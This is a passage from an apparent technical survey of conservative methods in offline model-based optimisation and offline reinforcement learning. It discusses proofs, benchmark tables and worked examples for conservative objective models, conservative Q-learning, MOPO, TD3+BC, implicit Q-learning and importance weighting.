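Trabucco and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the model's average prediction at the endpoints is no higher than the average true score there. The proof follows one training update at a time. The penalty changes the prediction at a design x in proportion to

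α × (average similarity of x to the logged designs − average similarity of x to the endpoints)

Two designs count as similar here if adjusting the network's prediction for one also changes its prediction for the other. The predictions therefore fall for designs that are more similar to the endpoints than to the logged designs.

The proof assumes that the true score changes no faster than some fixed rate as the design changes, and that the network's predictions can change faster than that. The first condition is hard to meet in protein design, where scores can shift abruptly. The proof also assumes a network so wide that its predictions respond almost linearly to changes in its weights, and it adds random noise to the endpoints, whereas the practical version uses the exact endpoints. There is no formula for how large α must be.

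Even when these assumptions hold, the result covers only the average over endpoints. Suppose the model underestimates 99 endpoints by 1 point each and overestimates one by 50. The average prediction is still below the average true score, but the search may well pick the overestimated design. For the chosen design, the bound has an extra term that grows with its distance from the other endpoints. The result also sets no limit on regret, because a model that gave every endpoint a terrible score would satisfy it. The three-line proof in the last section was stronger on both counts, but it needed a valid margin for every candidate.

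### The 2021 experiment

Trabucco and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks from Design-Bench, a public benchmark that they had also built. Its tasks differ in where the "true" scores of new designs come from:

| Task | Design | Size of a design | Logged designs | Source of the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | Chemical formula that stays superconducting at a high temperature | 86 numbers | 17,010 | Random forest fitted to measurements |
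| Ant Morphology | Body of a four-legged robot | 60 numbers | 10,004 | Simulator |
| D'Kitty Morphology | Body of another four-legged robot | 56 numbers | 10,004 | Simulator |
| Hopper Controller | Control policy of a one-legged robot | 5,126 numbers | 3,200 | Simulator |
| GFP | Fluorescent protein | 237 amino acids | 5,000 | Neural network fitted to measurements |
| TF Bind 8 | DNA that binds strongly to a certain protein | 8 letters | 32,898 | Measurements of every possible sequence |
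| UTR | DNA that raises a gene's expression | 50 letters | 140,000 | Neural network fitted to measurements |

In every task except Hopper, the log omits the best designs. For TF Bind 8, for example, it contains only the lower-scoring half of all sequences. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the worst design in the full dataset, including the omitted designs, and 1 is the best. Each method proposed 128 designs, and the reported result is the best true score among them, averaged over eight trials.

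On Ant Morphology, the best proposal from plain gradient ascent scored 0.293, although the log already contained a design that scored 0.565. On TF Bind 8, plain gradient ascent beat the conservative model by 0.977 to 0.945. The log there contains half of all possible sequences, so a search can hardly get far from the data even without a penalty. On GFP both methods scored 0.864, and on UTR they were nearly equal.

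The conservative model averaged 0.985 over the seven tasks, compared with 0.750 for plain gradient ascent. The next-best method, gradient ascent on the mean prediction of several separately trained models, averaged 0.852. About half of the conservative model's lead over this ensemble came from the Hopper task.

The Hopper task treats a whole control policy as a design. The 5,126 numbers are the weights of a neural network that moves the robot, and the score is its total reward in one simulated run of up to 1,000 time steps. To build the log, Trabucco and colleagues trained these networks 32 times with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and saved the weights 100 times during each training run. The score model learns from weights and total rewards, without any record of what the robot did. This makes prediction hard, partly because swapping two of the network's hidden units changes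 the list of weights but not the robot's behaviour. The best proposal from plain ascent scored 1.035, and the ensemble's best scored 1.586. The conservative model reached about 1.3 times the ensemble's score, or roughly 2.1, twice the score of the best logged policy.

These results depend on testing all 128 proposals, which is itself a round of trials. Trabucco and colleagues defend the protocol on the grounds that real projects usually test a batch of designs and deploy the best. For someone who can build only one design, the median proposal is more informative:

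| Task | Best logged design | Plain ascent | Ensemble minimum | Ensemble mean | Conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.471 | 0.469 | 0.386 |
| Ant Morphology | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.185 | 0.187 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty Morphology | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.746 | 0.748 | 0.885 |
| Hopper Controller | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.222 | 0.243 | 0.375 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.645 | 0.616 | 0.497 |
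| UTR | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.598 | 0.601 | 0.608 |

The conservative model's median score is far above that of plain ascent on both robot bodies and on Hopper, but on Superconductor, Ant and Hopper it is below the score of the best logged design. Someone who had to build a single Hopper policy would do better to copy the best one in the log than to pick one of the 128 proposals at random.

### Other ways to stay near the data

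A simpler method is to train an ensemble of several models on the same log and search for a design whose lowest prediction across the models is high. The models tend to agree near the data and disagree far from it, so using the minimum penalises unfamiliar designs without a special loss. This fails when all the models make the same mistake. In the one-variable example, any straight line fitted to the log would keep rising beyond x = 2, and so would the minimum of ten such lines.

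In the 2021 results, using the minimum of the ensemble's predictions raised the best score on Ant from 0.293 to 0.479, still below the best logged design. Averaged over all seven tasks, the score was 0.829 with the minimum and 0.852 with the mean. Since the mean is not pessimistic, most of the ensemble's benefit probably came from averaging out the errors of individual models.

Generative models take another approach: they learn what plausible designs look like. Bayes' rule gives the connection to score models:

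p(x | y) ∝ p(x) × p(y | x)

The left side is the distribution of designs with a desired score y. On the right, the score model provides p(y | x), and p(x) describes which designs are plausible. A generative method can learn p(x) and combine it with a score model, or learn the left side directly and generate designs for a requested score.

The direct approach did well on robot bodies in 2021. The median proposal from model inversion networks, which take this approach, scored 0.618 on Ant, better than both the conservative model and the best logged design. But a generative model must learn the shape of the whole design space. Conditioning by adaptive sampling combines a generative model with a score model, and its best proposal scored just 0.141 on Hopper, which has 5,126 variables and only 3,200 examples.

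*Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents SPADE, a method that measures closeness to the log directly. Its score model is a diffusion model, which turns random noise step by step into a plausible score for a given design. Repeating this many times gives a mean score μ̂ and a spread σ̂. An evolutionary search then looks for designs with a high μ̂ − σ̂, which has the form of a lower confidence bound but without a proof that the true score lies above it.

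The spread of logged scores mainly reflects noise in the measurements, so it need not grow where data are missing. SPADE therefore adds a support-proximity term. Let d(x) be the logarithm of the distance from x to its tenth-nearest logged design. The idea is to subtract a × d(x) from the mean and to impose a minimum spread that grows with d(x). A standard estimate of how densely the logged designs surround x is proportional to one over that distance raised to the power D, the number of design variables. Subtracting a × d(x) is therefore the same, up to a constant, as adding

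(a / D) × log p̂(x)

where p̂ is the estimated density. The subtraction thus does the job of p(x) in Bayes' rule without a separate generative model.

The loss that SPADE actually uses matches this idea only loosely. For the mean, it adds

max(0, μ̂(x) − average score of x's neighbours − 0.02 × d(x))

This term penalises a prediction that exceeds the neighbours' average by more than an allowance. The allowance grows with distance, so the term is more lenient further from the log. It also applies only to batches of logged designs, whereas conservative objective models train on the unfamiliar designs that a search produces. Yang and colleagues say that their proof about the density term motivates the method but does not directly justify the full algorithm.

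The support-proximity term still helped in SPADE's experiments. Adding it to a version that already had extra losses for accurate means and correct rankings raised the best score on each of six tasks, by 0.008 to 0.040. Without the term or these losses, the diffusion model scored 0.932 on Ant, against 0.878 for conservative objective models in the same comparison. Most of SPADE's advantage on that task therefore came from something other than the term.

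### Ranking instead of prediction

All these methods are meant to correct predicted scores, but a search only requires the designs to be ranked correctly. In 2025, Tan and colleagues trained score models to rank pairs of designs instead of predicting their scores, and reported that this produced better designs.

Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, give a theoretical argument for this. They call a design near-optimal if its true score is within ε of the best possible. The ranking error is the probability that the model scores a random near-optimal design no higher than a random design from outside that group. For a model trained on ranked pairs from a log of m designs, they show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

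ranking error ≤ share of logged pairs in the wrong order + 2R + 3√( ln(1/δ) / 2m ) + Δ

R measures how easily the class of models can fit random noise. Δ is the mismatch between the logged pairs and the pairs that matter, each made up of a near-optimal design and another design. More data shrinks the square-root term, but it does not reduce Δ if it resembles the old data.

For a model trained by ordinary regression, they derive

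ranking error ≤ (8 / γ²) × ( average squared error on the log + 2R + 3√( ln(1/δ) / 2m ) )

where γ is the smallest difference in true score between a near-optimal design and any other, and R now refers to the squared-error loss. The factor comes from the fact that a model can only reverse two designs whose scores differ by γ if it misjudges at least one of them by γ/2. With γ = 0.1, the factor is 800. Lyu and colleagues conclude that ranking has the tighter guarantee.

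The comparison is unfair because the regression bound has no mismatch term. Its proof treats the log as if half of its designs were near-optimal, but offline optimisation has no such log. The bound also needs a positive gap γ, which does not exist if the true score varies continuously, because some designs just inside the near-optimal group then score almost the same as others just outside it. Without that gap the bound is meaningless, but the weakness of the bound does not prove that regression performs badly.

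The analysis of Δ is more useful. Lyu and colleagues show that Δ is small when the near-optimal designs lie close to the log and the remaining logged designs resemble the designs outside the near-optimal group. This condition parallels the single-policy coverage that pessimism requires. They illustrate the analysis with Branin, a standard two-variable test function with three equally high peaks, using a log of only the worst 60% of designs. The regression model predicted too flat a surface and missed one of the high regions, while their ranking model recovered all three peaks. But the error of every model they tried rose with distance from the log.

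Their method, distribution-aware ranking, is meant to reduce the mismatch by choosing which pairs to train on. Nine in ten pairs contain one design from the top 20% of the log and one from the rest, and the other pairs come entirely from the top 20%. The method then runs ordinary gradient ascent without a conservative penalty. Its average rank among seven methods on five Design-Bench tasks was 1.6, compared with 2.6 for Tan and colleagues' ranking method and 3.0 for ROOT, a 2025 method by Dao and colleagues that learns to transform low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones. Some of the differences in score were small. On the DNA task TF Bind 10, for example, distribution-aware ranking scored 0.686 and Tan and colleagues' method scored 0.675, each with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

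A drawback of ranking is that its scores have no natural scale, so a user cannot tell whether a new design's advantage is large enough to justify the risk of building it. The user also cannot apply a margin in the original units, like those for A, B and C, to these scores. Lyu and colleagues leave conservative versions of ranking to future work.

### Accuracy where the search goes

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, ask how accurate a score model must be for the search to succeed. They begin with existing proofs that high average accuracy is not enough. Balkanski and Singer constructed a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. Anyone who can evaluate these functions can easily minimise them, and a modest number of samples is enough to predict their values well on average. Yet no algorithm given only a reasonable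 number of samples can guarantee a result much closer than 1/2 to the minimum. The minimum depends on a hidden grouping of the variables, and samples reveal most of the grouping but not the critical part. This is an impossibility result, so no penalty, ranking loss or generative model can overcome it without further assumptions.

Qian and colleagues propose a condition that is sufficient for some problems. The model's prediction must be within a fraction β of the true score at every design the search evaluates, but errors elsewhere do not matter. One such problem is choosing k items, such as sensor locations, when each item adds less the more have already been chosen. With exact scores and k = 10, the standard greedy search, which adds the best remaining item at each step, achieves at least 65% of the best possible total. Under their theorem, errors of up to 1% reduce this guarantee to 59%,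 and errors of up to 10% reduce it to 30%, because a small error can affect each of the ten choices.

This helps to explain why it makes sense to train on the endpoints of a simulated search, as conservative objective models do. But their loss only pushes predictions down at those endpoints, and the theorem requires predictions that are neither too high nor too low. A user also can't check this condition from the log, because the search may evaluate designs that nobody has measured.

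Qian and colleagues also built a method that links logged designs into chains of gradual improvement and trains a diffusion model on the chains. They report that it ranked 3.1 on average among 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks.

### Where conservative models stand

Yang and colleagues compared 24 methods on six tasks, again using the best of 128 proposals. Four were robot, material and DNA tasks like those above. The other two were a longer DNA task and one in which a design sets the shares of five text sources in a language model's training data.

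| Task | Best logged design | Plain ascent | Conservative objective models | ROOT | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.505 | 0.481 | 0.525 | 0.546 |
| Ant Morphology | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.878 | 0.965 | 0.978 |
| D'Kitty Morphology | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.929 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| Training-data mixture | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.815 | 0.905 | 1.019 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.923 | 0.937 | 0.986 | 0.923 |
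| TF Bind 10 | 0.511 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.915 |
| Mean rank among 24 methods | | 14.0 | 15.3 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

Conservative objective models are no longer competitive with the leading methods. They beat plain ascent on four of the six tasks, with an average score of 0.80 against 0.72. Their mean rank is worse than plain ascent's, but this is misleading because ranks don't measure the size of the differences. The mean rank therefore doesn't show the extent of plain ascent's collapse on Ant, which is the kind of failure the penalty is meant to prevent. On the training-data task, with only 472 logged mixtures, the best proposals from both the conservative model and ROOT were worse than the best logged mixture.

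The order of the leading methods is uncertain, because results for the same method vary between papers. On Superconductor, ROOT scored 0.525 in Yang and colleagues' table and 0.451 in Lyu and colleagues' table. This difference is more than three times the gap between ROOT and SPADE in the table above.

The scores that the benchmark treats as true are also uncertain on Superconductor, GFP and UTR, because they come from a second learned model when the design is new. That model was trained on more data than the methods under test, including better designs, but its predictions are still uncertain for designs unlike any measured one. The scoring models for GFP and UTR had rank correlations of about 0.85 and 0.86 with held-out measurements. Those measurements come from the same collections as the training data, so the correlations are little evidence of accuracy on newly invented sequences. The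 random forest for Superconductor averages measured values, so it cannot rate a new material above the best one in its training data.

The simulators score any robot consistently, but the scores are only as accurate as the simulated physics. Of the seven tasks in the 2021 experiment, only TF Bind 8 compares every proposal with a laboratory measurement. Plain ascent won on that task in 2021, but it lost to the conservative model by 0.014 in Yang and colleagues' table.

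## Conservative value estimates for policies that act over many steps

In the Hopper task of the last section, the score model learned only from each policy's weights and total reward. A log of every step contains far more information, because each entry records what a single action led to. Most offline reinforcement learning therefore estimates the value of each action in each situation, and the policy then favours actions with high estimates.

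### How one overestimate spreads

The action-value function Q(s, a) of a policy is the average total reward from taking action a in situation s and following the policy from then on. The reward is the immediate result of one step. Most methods multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, such as 0.99, once for each step of delay. The function satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

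where r is the reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is the action that the policy takes there.

Fitted-Q evaluation, which Jiang and Xie treat as the prototype of many practical methods, turns this equation into a series of ordinary regressions. Each round computes the right-hand side for every log entry, using the previous round's estimate of Q, and fits a new model to predict these targets from s and a. If every round were exact, each would multiply the largest error by at most γ. A method for finding a better policy also updates the policy between rounds to favour actions with high estimates.

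The log supplies s, a, r and s′, but the policy chooses a′, and the log may contain no example of that action in that situation. A neural network still returns a value for it. Suppose a support conversation passes through four situations, and only the last action earns a reward. In the last situation, the log contains only requests for a bank statement, which are worth 0.60. The network predicts 0.95 for closing the customer's account, which nobody has tried and is really worth 0.20, so the policy closes the account. Working backwards with γ = 0.99, the updates give the three earlier actions values of 0.94, 0.93 and 0.92. With the bank statement as the last action, the correct values would be 0.59, 0.59 and 0.58. Thousands of log entries for the earlier steps do not help, because their targets all derive from the same inflated prediction.

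Using one estimate as the target for another, called bootstrapping, can also make an error grow. Suppose a situation always leads back to itself with zero reward, and the network rates an unlogged action 0.1 higher than the logged one. Each update sets the logged action's estimated value Q to γ(Q + 0.1), so Q settles at 9.9 although the true value is zero. If rewards are positive and the network instead overrates the unlogged action by a fixed percentage, the estimates grow without limit when that percentage is above about 1%.

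Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much Q networks overestimated values on three logs from the simulated Hopper robot. With a standard safeguard, which trains two networks and uses the lower prediction, the values were still too high by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion. With 20 networks, they were too high by between 2,470 and 885,000. A policy that could act in the environment would try the overrated action and receive a lower reward than predicted, which would correct the estimate.

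Pessimistic value iteration would prevent these errors, but it needs valid margins, which neural networks lack.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar and colleagues' method, conservative Q-learning, builds the caution into the training loss:

α × average over logged situations of [ log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) over logged actions ]
  + ½ × average over log entries of ( Q(s, a) − r − γ Q̄(s′, a′) )²

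Here Q̄ is the previous round's estimate, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum over actions. Minimising it lowers the value estimates of all actions, and the highest estimates fall most. The term's gradient with respect to Q(s, a) is the action's softmax probability, which is exp Q(s, a) divided by the sum of exp Q(s, a') over all actions a'. Kumar and colleagues derive the term by finding the probability distribution over actions that maximises the expected value estimate plus an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability across actions. The maximum is exactly the log-sum-exp. Conservative objective models lower the estimates at search endpoints for the same reason, because an optimiser would otherwise pick those options.

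The next term raises the values of logged actions in proportion to how often they occur. If an action's softmax probability equals its logged frequency, the two terms' effects on its value cancel. The last line of the loss is the Bellman error, which keeps the estimates consistent with the logged rewards.

Training alternates between a step on this loss and a step that moves the policy toward actions with higher estimates. The policy moves slowly because one of Kumar and colleagues' theorems requires it to stay close to the softmax probabilities. When actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints, the method estimates the log-sum-exp from a sample of actions.

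With a large enough α, the policy's estimated value in each logged situation, averaged over the actions it takes, is at most its true value. The method may still overestimate single actions. Without the term that raises the estimated values of logged actions, the estimate is a lower bound for every action, but a much looser one. On the three Hopper logs, the full method underestimated the policy's value by 7 to 43 points, and the version without that term underestimated it by 23 to 157. The proofs cover tables of values, linear models and some idealised networks, but not the deep networks used in the experiments.

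### A familiar action against a better one

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see with a single step and two actions. Suppose the old support agent asked for a bank statement in 95% of tickets, with a mean reward of 0.6, and refunded at once in 5%, with a mean reward of 0.9. There is no next situation, so the Bellman error is just the gap between Q(a) and the mean reward r(a). At the minimum of the loss, its slope with respect to each Q(a) is zero:

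α( softmax(a) − β(a) ) + β(a)( Q(a) − r(a) ) = 0

where β(a) is the logged frequency of the action. Rearranging gives

Q(a) = r(a) − α( softmax(a) / β(a) − 1 )

The softmax probabilities depend on Q, so the two equations must be solved together. With α = 0.1, the solution is:

| Action | Logged frequency | Mean reward | Softmax probability | Penalty | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a bank statement | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.605 | −0.04 | 0.64 |
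| Refund at once | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.395 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

A policy that takes the action with the highest Q now asks for the statement. This reversal happens whenever α exceeds about 0.032.

The estimate for the statement is higher than its true mean, which the guarantee allows. A policy that follows the softmax probabilities has an average estimate of 0.47 and a true average of 0.72, so the bound holds for it. The bound fails for a policy that always asks for a statement, because its estimate of 0.64 is above its true value of 0.60.

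Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on the number of log entries, which does not appear in the formula. In a log of 200 tickets, the refund's 0.9 comes from ten trials, as many as configuration C had. The Hoeffding lower bounds are 0.49 for the statement and 0.43 for the refund, so caution is reasonable. In a log of 20,000 tickets, the refund has 1,000 trials, and the lower bounds are 0.59 for the statement and 0.85 for the refund. If the old agent chose at random, the refund is almost certainly better, but conservative Q-learning with α = 0.1 still chooses the statement and loses 0.3 per ticket. The Hoeffding rule would switch to the refund at about 290 tickets.

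In Kumar and colleagues' theory, the α needed for the lower bound falls as the log grows, so a user who keeps the same α for a larger log is being more cautious than the theorem requires.

They also show what the method optimises when the actions it lowers are those of the policy itself. It maximises the policy's estimated return minus α / (1 − γ) times the average of

D(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) ( π(a|s) / β(a|s) − 1 )

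where π(a|s) is the policy's probability of action a. In the example, D is 19 for a policy that always refunds and 0.05 for one that always asks for a statement. The best policy by this measure refunds 12% of tickets, up from 5% in the log. A policy that may randomise therefore moves a little toward the better action, even though one that must pick a single action gets it wrong.

### Penalising an uncertain world model

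Conservative Q-learning looks for unfamiliar actions only in logged situations, because training never needs a value for any other situation. A new policy may still reach situations that the log does not contain. MOPO, a method by Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, deals with unfamiliar situations as well. It learns a world model, which predicts the reward and the next situation, and trains the policy on simulated runs in this model. To stop the policy from profiting from the model's errors, it changes the reward to

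r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u is an upper limit on the model's error for that situation and action.

Yu and colleagues prove that the total of these reduced rewards in the model is no higher than the policy's true return. A wrong prediction matters only if the predicted next situations have a different average value from the real ones. That difference is at most c × u, where c depends on how widely values can vary. The gap between the policy's return in the model and in reality is the sum of γ times these differences along the simulated path, so setting λ = γc subtracts at least as much as the model could overestimate the return.

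It may also subtract far too much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, values can vary by 100, so λ is 99. A model that puts 1% of its probability on the wrong next situations then incurs a penalty of 0.99, almost the largest possible reward. In practice people tune λ, but the guarantee no longer holds if they choose a smaller value.

The error limit u also needs a substitute, because nobody knows the model's true error. MOPO trains several networks that each predict an average outcome and a spread around it. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), the original version used the largest predicted spread, which measures randomness in the outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead describes the usual penalty as disagreement between the networks, which measures lack of data. The two can differ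 widely. For example, if a coin flip decides the next situation and the log contains a million flips, the networks agree on the odds but each predicts a large spread. A penalty on disagreement would also shrink as the log gained more trials of the refund, unlike the penalty in conservative Q-learning with a fixed α.

A policy trained this way can go beyond what the log covers if the expected gain outweighs the penalty. MOReL, a similar method from the same year, instead ends the simulated run when the networks disagree too much. Yu and colleagues argue that their softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar situations. But *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) notes that MOPO's best results came from simulated runs only 0.5% to 1% as long as real ones, or five to ten steps for a 1,000-step robot task. The idea remains in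 use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), for example, applies this kind of penalty to train policies for real robots.

### Pulling the policy toward logged actions

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the value estimates alone and restrained the policy. They started from TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and added behaviour cloning, which means imitating the logged actions. The resulting method, TD3+BC, chooses the policy that maximises the average over log entries of

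λ Q(s, π(s)) − ( π(s) − a )²

where π(s) is the policy's action and a is the logged one. This changes one line of TD3's code, and the only other change is to rescale the description of each situation. The method also divides Q by its average size, as *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) explains, so that λ does not depend on the units of the reward.

TD3+BC treats an action as unfamiliar if it is far from the logged action in the same situation. If Q rises with slope k as the action increases, the policy moves λk/2 away from the logged action. More data of the same kind does not change this distance.

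Distance also works poorly when the log contains several good actions for the same situation. If half of the drivers at a fork steered 30 degrees left and the other half 30 degrees right, the squared term is smallest for driving straight ahead, which no driver did. Only the value estimates can move the policy away from that action, and the log contains no data on it. When the policy chooses from a list of actions, as the support agent does, methods of this type replace the distance with the logarithm of the policy's probability for the logged action.

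### Learning only from logged actions

Implicit Q-learning avoids asking the network about unlogged actions at all. In place of Q(s′, a′), the Bellman target uses V(s′), a separate estimate of how well good logged actions do in the next situation. The method fits two functions:

Q minimises the average of ( r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) )²
V minimises the average of wₐ ( Q(s, a) − V(s) )²

The weight wₐ is τ if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and 1 − τ if it is below. Fitting V with these weights is called expectile regression, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) uses it to obtain a high value without searching over actions. At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged action. If Q is 0.6 for the bank statement and 0.9 for the refund, V is 0.615 at τ = 0.5, 0.70 at τ = 0.9 and 0.85 at τ = 0.99.

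The policy then imitates the log but gives better actions more weight. As *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) writes it, the policy maximises the average over log entries of

exp( κ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) ) × log π(a|s)

where κ sets how strongly the policy favours high values. If κ is zero, this is plain imitation. In the example, the policy refunds 11% of tickets at κ = 3 and 51% at κ = 10. The refund has to overcome its low frequency, however well the log establishes that it is better.

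Implicit Q-learning treats an action as unfamiliar only if it is absent from the log. It removes overestimates for these untried actions, but rarely tried actions are still subject to the optimizer's curse. For example, if a refund was logged only once and that customer happened to be satisfied, its estimated value may be far too high. A value of τ near 1 then passes the inflated estimate back to earlier steps.

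### The first benchmark results

Most of these methods performed well on D4RL, a public collection of logs from simulated robots and other control tasks. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. In Kumar and colleagues' 2020 tests, conservative Q-learning scored 110.5 on a Hopper log that mixed random and expert runs, while no earlier method scored above 11.1. In one maze task with a four-legged robot, it scored 61.2 and all the others scored zero.

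Plain imitation did as well as conservative Q-learning on some logs. On a Hopper log of medium and expert runs, imitation scored 111.9 and conservative Q-learning 111.0. In Kumar and colleagues' own results, imitation scored 56.9 on one log of a robot hand turning a pen, while the better version of their method scored 40.3. This is an exception to their claim that only their method beat imitation on robot-hand tasks.

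A year later, Fujimoto and Gu's TD3+BC matched the leading scores in less than half the computing time. They also found that conservative Q-learning's scores dropped sharply on many tasks when they removed details that weren't part of its main idea, such as training the policy by imitation first. Researchers who have only a log must guess whether such details help, because they can't test the policy in a live environment.

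Fujimoto and Gu also ran each finished policy for ten episodes and looked at the worst one. TD3 policies trained in the live environment varied little between episodes, while those trained offline often had episodes far below their own average. Results also depended on exactly when training stopped. Their own method had both problems. A good average benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to the next single run, which is what matters to a hospital or a robot's owner.

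### Comparisons with equal tuning budgets

These early comparisons had another weakness: the amount of tuning in the live environment varied between papers. Jackson and colleagues set out to make the cost of this tuning visible. They required each algorithm to use one fixed range of settings for all tasks, and then proceeded as follows:

1. Train 20 policies with settings drawn at random from the algorithm's range.
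2. Run each policy in the environment many times and keep the scores.
3. Draw eight of the 20 policies and simulate a tuning process that can observe one noisy episode at a time. It uses an upper confidence bound to decide which policy to try next.
4. After each episode, select the policy that seems best so far and record its true average score.
5. Repeat the simulated tuning 500 times.

They applied this to ten algorithms on nine D4RL logs, covering walking robots, a robot hand, a kitchen and mazes. No algorithm did well on all nine. The best two were implicit Q-learning and ReBRAC, which *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced as an extension of TD3+BC. ReBRAC applies the imitation penalty to the value estimates as well as the policy, with a separate strength for each, and uses larger networks and batches. It came first for at least one tuning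 budget on five of the logs, and implicit Q-learning did so on four.

MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, which combines a world model with conservative Q-learning, did badly outside the walking tasks. None ranked higher than sixth of ten on those logs or beat plain imitation at any budget. Their original papers had tested them only on movement tasks. The ranges of settings also came from those papers, so the poor results do not show that world models are useless elsewhere. When Jackson and colleagues combined MOPO's world model with ReBRAC's policy training, the new method beat the older world-model methods on six of the nine logs and tied with MOPO on the other three.

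Conservative Q-learning has also lost its early lead. Jackson and colleagues built a common framework for combining parts of earlier algorithms, but left this method out because they judged its performance too weak to justify its complexity. Their own version of conservative Q-learning scored 1.4 on a log of expert Hopper runs, whereas Kumar and colleagues had reported 109.9. The code and settings differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the gap fits Fujimoto and Gu's finding that the method is sensitive to details.

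The strongest algorithm in Jackson and colleagues' paper was their own TD3-AWR, which replaces ReBRAC's plain imitation with the weighted imitation of implicit Q-learning. It beat ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine logs and lost at every budget on one. It beat implicit Q-learning at every budget on seven. They designed TD3-AWR after seeing how those two algorithms performed on the same logs, so it still needs a test on new tasks.

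More tuning sometimes made the selected policy worse, because the optimizer's curse also affected live testing. On one Hopper log, some ReBRAC policies scored higher than the others in their best episode but lower on average. After a single episode each, the tuning process often selected one of these policies, and only further episodes corrected the mistake.

The procedure uses live episodes, so it measures how good a policy each algorithm yields after some trials. An organisation that cannot run trials must instead pick one policy before seeing any of these scores. Jackson and colleagues call this case zero-shot offline reinforcement learning.

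### Less uniform underestimation

The refund example shows one way a penalty can be too blunt. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to reduce excessive pessimism by changing the Bellman target. Their targets include several logged rewards in a row before using the network's estimate, so less of the target depends on the network. The later rewards reflect the old policy's actions, which draws the estimates toward that policy's values and reduces the need for a separate penalty. Kim and Oh report consistent gains over single-step methods on D4RL and prove that, under their assumptions, the learned policy does at least as well as the old one.

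*Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Iwaki and Osogami, 2026) addresses another kind of uniformity, in which a penalty lowers all of an action's possible returns equally. Distributional methods learn the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average, and usually represent it by quantiles. The 5% quantile, for example, is the return that a policy falls below in 5% of runs. CODAC, an earlier conservative method, subtracts the same amount from every quantile of an action's return, although the amount can differ between actions.

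Iwaki and Osogami object that some quantiles are much harder to estimate than others. For an action with N log entries in a given situation, they show that one update's error at a quantile is, with high probability, at most about

(1 / f) × √( ln(2M/δ) / 2N )

where M is the number of pairs of situation and action, δ is the allowed chance of failure, and f is the density of returns near that quantile. The density is low in the tails, where few runs end up. If returns are normally distributed, the margin at the 5% quantile is almost four times the margin at the median. Subtracting the tail's margin everywhere would be far too cautious in the middle.

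Their method must estimate this uncertainty because f is unknown. It trains ten networks and, for each quantile, subtracts a multiple of the spread between their predictions. They compared it with CODAC on one simulated inventory task, using a log that mixed expert and random runs. Over ten training runs each, the new method learned more steadily and finished with a higher average return. It also had a better average over the worst 10% of results. The results for each method used its best setting, chosen from five for the new method and six for CODAC.

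It is unclear whether penalising each quantile differently caused the improvement. When a policy maximises the average return, only the average penalty across quantiles matters, apart from small approximation errors. How the penalty varies across quantiles matters directly only when policies are chosen by the tail, such as the worst 10% of results. Unlike CODAC's penalty, the new method's also tends to shrink where the networks have enough data to agree, and this alone could explain the higher average. Subtracting the networks' average spread equally from all quantiles would separate the two explanations, but Iwaki and Osogami compared their method only with CODAC.

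## Estimating the value of an untried policy from logs

The methods in the last section train a policy using lowered value estimates. A company with a finished candidate policy only needs to estimate the average result that policy would achieve. It can do this with a score model, but the estimate then depends on predictions for actions that may barely appear in the log. If the log records the behaviour policy's probabilities, the company can also reweight the logged results directly.

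### Reweighting logged results

Inverse propensity weighting multiplies each logged result r by an importance weight w and averages the products:

V̂ = average of w r, where w = π(a|s) / β(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the candidate's probability of taking the logged action a in situation s, and β(a|s) is the behaviour policy's probability, or propensity. An action that the candidate takes four times as often as the behaviour policy counts four times. The estimate is unbiased because an action logged with probability β and weighted by π/β contributes, on average, as much as if the candidate had taken it with probability π. This requires the correct propensity for every entry. An analyst estimating the propensities from a kidney-stone log without stone sizes would get them wrong.

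Suppose the support agent's log has five tickets. In the first three, the payment record clearly shows a double charge, and the candidate refunds such tickets much more often than the old agent did.

| Ticket | Double charge | Action | Old probability | Candidate's probability | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Ask for statement | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | Clear | Ask for statement | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |
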